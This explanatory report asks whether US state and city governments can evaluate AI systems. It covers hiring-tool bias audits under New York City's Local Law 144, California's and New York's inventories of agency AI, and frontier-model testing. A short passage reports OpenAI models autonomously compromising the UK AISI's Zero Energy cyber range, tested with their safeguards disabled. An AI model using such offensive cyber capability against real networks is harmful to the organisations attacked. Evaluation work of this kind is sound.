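# Can state and local governments build the capacity to evaluate AI systems?

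## What evaluating an AI system takes and what states must now do

Evaluating an AI system means measuring what it does, either by running it or by analysing its outputs. An audit checks a system, or the organisation behind it, against a stated standard or law. Some auditors only read documents, so an audit may not include any evaluation. AI developers do most of the evaluating themselves, with some help from private firms and a few national institutes.

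The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but states and cities have written AI laws of their own. Several of these laws require state, county or city governments to test AI systems, audit them, or supervise whoever does. In *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, Caroline Siegel Singh (2026) of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, argues that agencies often receive such duties without the expertise, people or money to carry them out. How much they need depends heavily on the kind of system. Checking a hiring tool for bias takes relatively few resources, while testing the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities takes far more.

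### Checking a hiring tool for bias

Employers use software to screen CVs, score recorded interviews and rank applicants. Such software is one kind of automated decision system, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about people. The usual bias check is mostly arithmetic. For each group of applicants, an analyst works out the selection rate, which is the share that the tool sent on to the next stage, and then compares the groups:

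impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply, and the tool advances 120 of the men and 63 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.70. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The analyst also has to check whether chance could explain the gap. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred with 700 applicants, but could easily do so with 70.

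Getting honest records is harder than doing the arithmetic. Many applicants do not state their race or sex. The employer usually holds the outcomes while the vendor holds the software, and each can say that the other has the missing data. An employer that wants a clean result can leave out the applicants the tool rejected earliest, or pool several kinds of job to hide a bad ratio in one of them. It can also declare that a human makes the real decision, which may exempt the tool from the law. Recalculating the ratio from the employer's summary table will not reveal any of this.

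An inspector might be able to tell whether the tool treats groups differently by examining the raw applicant log. An inspector might also be able to tell by sending the tool pairs of invented applications, identical except for a name or some other sign of group membership, and checking whether the scores differ.

### Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models. State laws define them mainly by the computing power used to train them. Evaluators of these models want to know, preferably before release, what a model could do if misused, such as break into a company's network or help someone make a chemical weapon.

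The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government's technology department, evaluates AI systems' abilities in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. A recent example of its work is Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that experts build to test whether a model can carry out an attack from first access to the end without human help. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, when designing its newer ranges. For Zero Energy, AISI tightened the security controls and did not deliberately leave a way in.

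AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026), experts had spent five months building the range and expected it to hold for some time. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power.

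The test was cheap to run but expensive to build, and a new model made it obsolete in an afternoon. A testing office therefore has to keep building new tests.

AISI also needed access to versions of the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so that it could measure everything they were able to do, including tasks they would normally refuse. If a developer keeps a model's inner workings private, only the developer can supply such a version. AISI has noted that its ranges lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, so solving one does not show that a model could beat an alert security team.

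Much of the skill in testing a model lies in getting it to perform at its best. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that a model's performance depends increasingly on its scaffolding, the tools and software that surround it. Testers have to try different set-ups, or they will underestimate the model. They then have to read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, IFP expects testers to borrow specialists from agencies such as the Department of Energy.

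The two jobs compare as follows.

| What it takes | Checking a hiring tool for bias | Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|
| People | One or two data analysts, and a lawyer who knows discrimination law | Machine-learning engineers, security researchers, specialists in chemistry and biology |
| Computing power | A laptop | Large-scale computing; IFP budgets 8% on top of staff and overhead |
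| Access | Raw applicant records, and the tool itself for paired tests | The model before release, including a version without safeguards |
| Legal authority | Power to demand records from employer and vendor without waiting for a complaint | The developer's agreement, or a power to compel access |

### Three levels of capacity

Few governments need to do everything in that table, and it helps to separate three levels of capacity.

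At the document review level, staff can spot what is missing or implausible in a developer's or agency's submission. For example, a reviewer might notice that a company's safety report covers cyberattack risks but not biological ones, although the company had promised to test for both.

Audit supervision means that staff can judge someone else's audit and repeat it where needed. For the hiring tool, they would recalculate the impact ratio from the raw log. For a frontier model, they might ask why the auditor tested an older version than the one on sale, and judge whether the answer makes sense.

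At the level of direct testing, staff can run the system themselves and find faults that others missed or hid.

The useful test of any public body is whether it could find a fault that the system's developer or user had missed or hidden. Document review can reveal some of these faults, since people who conceal things tend to contradict themselves, but it will not catch a false report that is complete and consistent. Supervising an audit catches more, if staff can access the data the auditor used. Only direct testing can reliably find a fault that nobody has written down.

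Some public evidence suggests that AISI meets this standard. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released alongside their mid-2026 models. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that the companies didn't credit to it, but there is no public sign of this.

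### What the national institutes cost

That counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement agency. Until 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and most writing about it uses that name.

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. Most of its job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus a pension contribution of almost 29% of base salary. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British figure of roughly $80 million.

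Other budget figures for CAISI differ a little depending on what they include. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), lists $11 million for the center and a request to raise this to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. IFP and Transformer both give about $15 million for 2026 because they add half of a two-year, $10 million loan. By Transformer's count, AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

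IFP estimated the staff, computing and contracts CAISI would need for each task that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. A limited center, able to run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. A center able to do all the assigned tasks would need $84 million a year. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 for a typical technical employee, or about $350,000 with benefits and overhead, and expects senior researchers to cost more.

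At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people, and a state that wanted a team of ten would spend $3.5 million a year before buying any computing. A state might pay less than the federal government does, and it would have no reason to take on CAISI's work on foreign models or international standards. But the proportions would probably be similar, with most of the money going to people whom AI companies also want to hire.

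CAISI's recent history suggests that money and talent are not sufficient either. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but adds that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to them. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor resigned after a few months, and as of November the head of NIST was filling in. States have nearly the opposite problem, because their legislatures can give an office legal authority quite quickly, but the office then has to find the staff.

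### The duties now in state law

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models that requires transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. A critical safety incident is a serious event involving a frontier model that the developer must report to the state. The strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Other laws cover hiring software, prohibited uses of AI, or the systems that state agencies use.

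The last column below gives the lowest level of capacity at which staff could meaningfully carry out the duty. These levels are a judgement, since the statutes do not use these terms.

| Law | Duty for the government | Who holds it | Status | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Receive reports of critical safety incidents; enforce safety frameworks | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Took effect January 2026 | Document review |
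| New York RAISE Act | Oversee frontier developers' safety frameworks; receive incident reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Enacted | Document review |
| Illinois frontier law | Oversee safety frameworks and incident reports, with private auditors checking developers | State officials | Enacted | Audit supervision |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforce yearly bias audits of hiring software | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Enforcement began July 2023 | Audit supervision |
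| Illinois HB 3773 | Investigate discrimination through AI in employment | Department of Human Rights | Took effect January 2026 | Audit supervision |
| Texas HB 149 | Investigate prohibited uses of AI, with power to demand information | Attorney general | Took effect January 2026 | Document review |
| California AB 302 | List the high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies every year | Department of Technology | First report fell due January 2025 | Document review |

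None of these duties strictly requires a state to run a frontier model itself. New York comes closest to aiming for that, and it also plans a university testing centre.

The table probably makes the laws look slightly stronger than they are. An office can review incident reports by reading them, but it won't learn about incidents that the developer did not report. Inventories have the same problem, because the difficult cases are the systems that agencies leave off. California's own expert group anticipated this. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which third-party evaluators and protected whistleblowers would supply information beyond what companies disclose. Both would help a state with few technical staff, but the state would still need someone who can tell a good evaluation from a bad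 one, or a serious complaint from a confused one.

Colorado is missing from the table because its position is unsettled. Bommasani and colleagues write that the state enacted a duty of care, aimed at algorithmic discrimination, for those who develop or use AI systems. By October 2026 the law was in litigation as part of the wider dispute between the states and Washington.

### Washington's attempts to stop the states

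That dispute became formal on December 11, 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over those laws. It also put some federal broadband money at risk. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

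An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, generally requires an act of Congress or a court ruling that an existing federal law conflicts with the state's. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more six months after Trump's order than before it.

Congress came closer in June 2026. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Besides suspending state AI laws, the draft would have authorised $100 million for CAISI and made it responsible for licensing private bodies to audit models. According to Transformer, most Democrats found the preemption clause too broad, which all but ended the draft's chances in that Congress.

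The state duties therefore remain in force for now. But the threat may still discourage legislatures from funding a technical office, and engineers from joining one, because the law behind it could disappear within a year or two.

### Can states see the federal results?

If a state could read the results of federal tests, it would need far fewer testers of its own. The federal government tests frontier models under an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers who volunteer give the government access to any model that crosses a secret threshold, for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive it. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*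 (2026) in September.

The important provision for states covers who receives the assessments. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share them with AI developers and researchers. State regulators are not named as recipients. They could previously read CAISI's public reports, but in June the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments. Budd asked the White House to let publication continue "to the extent possible". In November, the Associated Press reported that the center was still not publishing.

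States therefore appear to have no regular way to see federal results. They might ask a developer what the government found, but the developer may not be allowed to share classified material.

States can reuse testing methods more easily than findings. In October 2026, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISSI, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test as an aid to government agencies. AISI offers Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free. A state could start with tools like these instead of building its own, if it had staff who knew how to use them and interpret the output.

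### Should states be doing this at all?

There are strong practical reasons to leave frontier testing to national bodies. A model is the same in every state, so fifty state laboratories would mostly repeat one another's work while competing for the same few hundred specialists. Developers give AISI early access partly because it is a single trusted institute with government security behind it, and they would presumably be less willing to give an unprotected model to many separate offices. National agencies also hold relevant classified knowledge, especially on nuclear and biological weapons.

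This argument's weak point is its assumption that a national body does the work and tells others what it found. The American one does not currently publish, and its independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. Supporters think this could bring the center more influence and money, while critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials might soften its findings to suit the industry. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under the new federal process, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The proposed remedy is to use federally funded research centers as assessors. These are also national institutions,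 and nothing in the proposal depends on the states.

Siegel Singh argues that states can correct a bad rule sooner than Congress can, because their legislatures work on shorter cycles, can run pilots, and can write laws that expire unless renewed. Bommasani and colleagues also see room for states to try new policies, as long as they work towards common rules and avoid imposing different obligations on developers in each state.

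The practical objections are much weaker for hiring software and benefits systems. These systems differ from place to place, local employers and agencies hold the records, and states already enforce discrimination law. Neither national institute was set up to check these systems. The check described earlier involves nothing secret and needs a handful of staff at most. To match AISI on frontier models, a state would need a budget of tens of millions of dollars. A smaller team that can read a safety report critically and question an auditor is more realistic and closer to what current laws require.

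## New York City's attempt to check hiring software

New York City was the first place in the world to make employers commission bias audits of their hiring software and publish the results, according to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). The city began enforcing the law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. Supervising these audits takes simple arithmetic and ordinary business records, so it is about the easiest AI oversight task a local government could take on. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, concluded that the city was not supervising the audits effectively.

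### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score, categorise or make recommendations about people. It applies only when the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening job applicants or employees up for promotion. It excludes spam filters and spreadsheets.

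Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and they have posted a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use the tool and which qualities it assesses. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for meeting these requirements, though a vendor can arrange one audit for many customers to rely on.

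A first violation costs up to $500, and each later one costs between $500 and $1,500. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so 30 days could cost as much as $44,000. Each candidate who receives no notice adds another violation.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an agency that mainly enforces consumer law, checks whether employers have met these duties. It does not decide whether a tool discriminates, and it passes complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, explains that Local Law 144 requires no particular action when an audit shows a gap between groups. An employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although it still has to obey discrimination law.

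The department also had to define "substantially assist", and did so narrowly. Under its final rule, a tool counts only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight falls outside the law. An employer that uses software to search a CV database for people to invite to apply is also outside it, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

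The rule bars auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the department doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

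### What an impact ratio shows

If a tool selects 200 of 400 men (50%) and 105 of 300 women (35%), the impact ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.70, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The tool would have had to select 15 more women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one worked example in the city's rule, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer with those results would satisfy the law by posting them.

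A ratio of 0.70 does not show the cause of the gap. The men may have had more relevant experience, or the tool may have marked people down for career breaks, which women take more often. The ratio also does not show whether the tool picks people who go on to do the job well. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, so it could miss a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants.

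Missing answers can change the result a lot. Suppose another 100 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected 60 of them. The auditor has to report the number of applicants who didn't state their sex but leaves them out of the calculation. If the 60 selected were all men and the 40 rejected were all women, the true ratio would be about 0.55. If the 60 were all women and the 40 were all men, the two sexes would have almost identical selection rates. The published figure would be 0.70 in both cases. The department does not let auditors infer missing information about sex or race.

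Pooled data can also hide a large gap at one company. An audit may combine applicants from several employers that use the same tool, including employers that hire for quite different jobs.

For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median, the score that splits the whole sample in half. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this test cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women might score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.0 between the two groups' shares. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top 20, no woman gets an interview.

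### Few employers posted an audit

Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find published results from only five companies. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) counts 19 audits in the first six months. By September 2024, a public tracker listed 25 companies, two of which had taken their reports down, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

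Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) made a much fuller count in *Auditing the Audits*, finding 116 audits in 44 reports that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. Some of the earlier counts used different units, so the numbers do not form a clear trend. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours, because the city appeared to have no public collection of the reports and employers posted them in many different places. Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results.

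The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, while an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap probably exaggerates the problem, since some applicant-tracking software does no scoring and some of these companies may not use it for jobs in New York. But nobody outside a company can tell which explanation applies. Employers have so much latitude to decide whether the law covers them that a missing audit is not evidence of a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues named "null compliance."

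In the 13 audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But employers with poor results may have been less willing to publish them. Gerchick and colleagues also found that the tools could often have failed the rule when the analysis accounted for applicants whose sex or race was missing.

### What the state's auditors found

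The Comptroller's audit covers July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the audit methods. The auditors interviewed staff at the department, the Commission on Human Rights and the Office of Technology and Innovation, the city's central technology agency. They also read the department's procedures, tested its complaint system and re-examined its review of 32 companies with published audits.

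The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, their data and methods, the independence of the people who carried them out, and how employers had posted the results.

The 17 are possible violations, and no investigator has confirmed them all. A stricter reviewer will always find more, and employers' explanations might rule some out. But even if half were ruled out, the department would have missed most of the rest.

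The complaint system also worked badly. The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department received very few real complaints about hiring tools in those two years, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

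The auditors criticized the department for not using the technical help it had. Washington Legal Foundation reports that the department acknowledged its limited technical capability. It had arranged for the Office of Technology and Innovation to help it assess tools, and it had an "Enforcement Workbook" for investigating cases. According to DLA Piper, staff neither followed the workbook nor consulted the technology office when they decided whether an employer had broken the law. The auditors thought the same had probably happened beyond the 32 companies.

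The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools.

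The department would not study why so few people complain or set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also declined to investigate all of the possible violations the auditors had found, although it said it might look at some of them. Law firms have tended to present the audit as a sign of tougher enforcement to come. The department's reply only partly supports that view, because the department still relies on complaints, which are rare.

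### Why the department found so little

A shortage of skilled staff, a version of which the department offered as an explanation, does not explain its results for the 32 companies very well. The Comptroller's auditors found their 17 possible violations by reviewing the same published audits. Checking whether an employer has posted its summary properly, or whether an auditor has a stake in the vendor, requires patience and a checklist more than engineering skill. One competent analyst could probably read 32 summaries in a few weeks. For harder questions, such as whether the data suited the method, the department could have called the technology office.

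Lack of skill may still have mattered indirectly. Staff who don't understand a subject often don't know when to ask for help, and they may accept a convincing table of ratios because they can't see what is missing from it. An in-house specialist might have noticed that the workbook was going unused. But this is a reason to hire one or two people with the right background, not to build a laboratory.

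The law itself explains more of the silence from other employers. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* describes employers as having "unfettered discretion" to determine whether the law covers them. An employer that decides it is exempt does not have to register the decision or give a reason. Hilke Schellmann, interviewed by Columbia News Service, said that many employers avoid the law by claiming some human involvement in hiring. The law can cover a tool even when a person takes part, but that makes little practical difference if nobody asks the employer how much weight it gives the tool's score.

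Industry lobbying helped produce this definition, according to a study by Groves and colleagues that Gerchick and colleagues summarise. The Comptroller has raised a similar concern about the city's own AI systems, which agencies report themselves (City & State, 2026).

But a wide exemption cannot explain the result for the 32 companies, because they had all published audits as if the law applied to them. Nor does it explain why the department so rarely challenged the companies that published nothing. According to Timko and Schmidt, the law allows the department to look for violations on its own initiative. It could have searched federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, as the Comptroller's auditors did to look for employers and vendors that the law might cover.

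The department waited for complaints instead. In January 2024 its spokesman said complaints drove enforcement and none had arrived, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). There were still none that September. A working helpline would probably have brought in only a few, because rejected applicants rarely know that software scored them. The department asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, along with any notice they received. Applicants would normally learn about the tool from that notice, so employers that ignore the law entirely are the hardest to complain about.

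The narrow definition and the reliance on complaints made each other worse, because employers could quietly decide they were exempt and the department did not routinely check those decisions. Hiring more data scientists would have changed little while both remained in place. But if the department had looked for cases itself, it would soon have needed more technical skill, because employers would have disputed what their software does and how much it influences a decision.

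### The level of capacity the city reached

Over those two years, the department managed only part of document review. Staff read published summaries but missed most of the problems that other readers flagged, and they had no reliable way to tell when a required summary was missing.

Supervising the audits would have meant obtaining the applicant records behind a summary and recalculating the ratios. Published accounts of the Comptroller's findings do not mention the department doing this. Employers have to post the results but do not have to file the raw data with the city, so staff would have had to ask for it. Groves and colleagues found that even the private auditors, whom employers pay, had trouble getting the data they needed. Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents workers, told the *Wall Street Journal* that there was "no way to verify the information" in a published audit, which is true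 for the public and was true in practice for the department.

The demonstrations the department has now promised would help staff decide whether a tool falls under the law, but they are unlikely to reveal much bias, because the vendor chooses the examples. An inspector looking for bias would want to submit matched applications and compare the scores.

### A new commissioner and more analysts

The department has changed a good deal since the audit. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became its commissioner in early 2026. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it now has a Research and Analytics Division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department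 contacts them.

Levine's plan for AI stresses the enforcement of existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (October 2026). Local Law 144 is one of these, but it competes with other priorities for the department's attention. WilmerHale's account of those priorities also includes personalised pricing, hidden fees, subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and customer-service chatbots. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the council has ordered a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, but while the study may produce better evidence, it does not give inspectors any new access.

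Connecticut's new law on hiring software, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's framework but requires notices and leaves out the yearly bias audit, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. As a result, the state won't have to supervise auditors, but applicants and regulators will have fewer figures to look at. Courts may still consider an employer's own bias testing in a discrimination case.

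New York's new division has already shown that the city can use data analysts in a case against a large company. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers. Its leader, Sam Krinsky, described its plans in terms of wage and hour enforcement, so hiring software may not be a priority. But analysts who can work through a delivery company's pay records could also recalculate an impact ratio. They would need the employer's applicant log, which Commissioner Levine may be able to demand. WilmerHale notes that Levine has subpoena power, but describes it in the context of consumer cases.

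## California and New York counting their own AI systems

Until recently, California and New York had no list of the AI systems their own agencies use. By comparison, the New York City inspectors who missed most of the problems in published hiring audits did know which companies had published them. Listing agencies' systems should be easier than supervising private employers, because the agencies belong to the same government and hold the contracts. Both states made their lists by asking the agencies, and California's first count found no systems.

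### What California's law asks for

AB 302, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023, requires the California Department of Technology to compile a "comprehensive inventory" of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies (LegiScan, *AB 302*, 2023). The inventory covers systems that agencies use, are developing or buying, or have proposed. The department reports the results to two legislative committees every year until 2029.

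An automated decision system is software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. The system is high-risk if it assists or replaces decisions that have "a legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. This definition is wider than New York City's for hiring tools because the software only has to assist the decision, so a parole agent who overrules a score is still using a high-risk system.

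For each system, the department must describe the decision it is used for, the alternatives to using it, any research on how well it works, the data it uses and any safeguards. The law does not require anyone to test the system or require the department to verify what agencies report, and it sets no penalty for leaving a system out. The University of California, the courts, the legislature and most boards are exempt.

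The department told lawmakers it expected the work to cost $1.24 million at the start for five contractors, then $2.04 million a year for five full-time staff and four contractors, according to the bill analyses collected in CalMatters' *AB 302* (2023). A later analysis put the one-time cost at $3.28 million, which is the sum of the two earlier figures and so may be the total for the first year. The department also warned that nobody tracked these systems centrally.

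AB 302 passed with no votes against it and no funding. Bills without funding are common in California, where the annual budget usually pays for new duties. But the governor's January 2024 budget proposal, in State of California's *Department of Technology*, listed requests for broadband, intrusion detection and information security, and none for AB 302. Lawmakers can add money later in the year, and a department with more than 1,000 posts could have reassigned a few people. Still, the first inventory would have given five people little to do.

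### The first count found none

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) describes how the department surveyed 204 agencies. It emailed instructions to their technology chiefs, put the legal definition on the form and sent weekly reminders. It received 198 replies, and no agency reported a high-risk system. The department gave fraud detection as a good example of the benefits of automated decisions. The state's unemployment agency, which used software to detect fraud, was among the agencies that reported no high-risk systems.

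Victoria Copeland of UCLA and Stevie Glaberson of Georgetown Law requested the underlying records and described the result in a CalMatters commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026). They received one spreadsheet, with a column headed "Is ADS used" and the word "no" beside each agency. Taken literally, the answers meant that the agencies used no automated decision systems, high-risk or not. The researchers saw no sign that the department had asked anything further.

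The department did not really dispute this. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told reporters that agencies had to interpret the law for themselves. "I only know what they report back up to us," he said in CalMatters' *State claims there’s zero high-risk AI in California government*. He added that even when the department has a contract on file, it does not know whether or how an agency uses the software.

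### The second count found six

The next inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June. The department surveyed 182 agencies, fewer than for the previous inventory, mainly because the California State University answered once instead of campus by campus. Four agencies reported high-risk systems, of which six were in use, one was in development and one had been abandoned. The last column below is a judgement about where someone could have found each system without the survey.

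| System in use | Agency | What it does | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Scores prisoners' needs from a 74-question interview and recommends rehabilitation programmes | Prison regulations; analysis of AB 302 |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Predicts from age, gender and criminal record whether police will arrest someone for a felony within three years of release | Prison regulations |
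| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Recommends sanctions for parole violations and whether to end parole | Prison regulations |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | University contracts |
| Turnitin's AI writing detector | California State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | University contracts |
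| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment Development Department | Sorts unemployment claims by risk of fraud | State contracts; reports on the agency's fraud checks |

Several of these systems were old and well known. A March 2023 committee analysis of AB 302, written seven months before the bill became law, named COMPAS as a tool used in California's prisons. Johnson's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* reports that prison officials have used COMPAS for at least a decade, and that a fraud detection system at the unemployment agency paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020.

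Johnson reports that the department credited the higher count to a more thorough evaluation, including meetings with agencies. This can explain only part of the change. The department says it met with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Agencies could withdraw systems after those meetings, and six agencies withdrew seven, but the meetings could not uncover a system at an agency that had answered "no". The six systems probably appeared because the instructions were more detailed, or because the first result had been embarrassing. The department also let agencies add systems after the deadline.

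Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. One was a cybersecurity tool, and another was a camera system whose automated features were switched off. The Department of Rehabilitation withdrew a system called "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" on the grounds that it only compiled data, which the law exempts. That may be true, but it is hard to tell without looking at the system. The Department of Technology agreed with all seven withdrawals but stressed that under the state's "federated governance" each agency makes its own decision.

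The descriptions of the remaining systems also come from the agencies. The unemployment agency said it tracks false positives (honest claims that the software flags) but gave no rate. It promised a thorough analysis if it ever detected bias. The California State University acknowledged outside studies in which Turnitin wrongly flagged students' work, especially work by non-native English writers, but gave no figures from its own campuses. A competent reviewer would have asked both agencies for error rates by group.

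### What critics say is still missing

Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that no agency reported. One is the Uniformity Assessment System, which they say has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians. The other is a model that predicts the health risks of people on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people with low incomes, and whether they use too few services. The agencies might be able to argue that neither system fits the legal definition, but nobody has had to, because the department published reasons only for systems that agencies first reported and then withdrew.

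Johnson points to other omissions, including Poppy, the state's AI assistant for employees, and the California State University's contract for ChatGPT. These are weaker examples, because an assistant that drafts documents is high-risk under the law only if staff use it to help make decisions about people. Someone would have to check whether they do.

The definition may also exclude software that has done serious harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302* (2023) describes CalWIN, a benefits system that wrongly ended people's benefits and denied Medicaid to foster children because its programmers had translated policy into code incorrectly. A program that applies fixed eligibility rules may involve no machine learning or statistics. One agency used roughly that reasoning to withdraw its funding portal from the 2026 inventory.

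### New York State had a warning first

New York's State Comptroller audited the state's use of AI before the state published its inventory of AI systems. The April 2025 audit covered January 2019 to November 2024 and examined the state's overall AI policy and four agencies: the Office for the Aging and the departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation. According to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, the auditors found that the eight-page policy had two sentences on managing bias, that there was too little training, and that the state had no inventory. None of the four agencies had regularly checked whether its AI was accurate and unbiased.

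Two of the agencies had systems with obvious risks. The corrections department used AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls, under a contract that did not require the vendor to reduce bias. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had exempted its facial recognition software from the AI policy, although the Office of Information Technology Services, the state's central technology agency, had determined that the policy applied. The auditors recommended that the DMV and the technology office review the software together.

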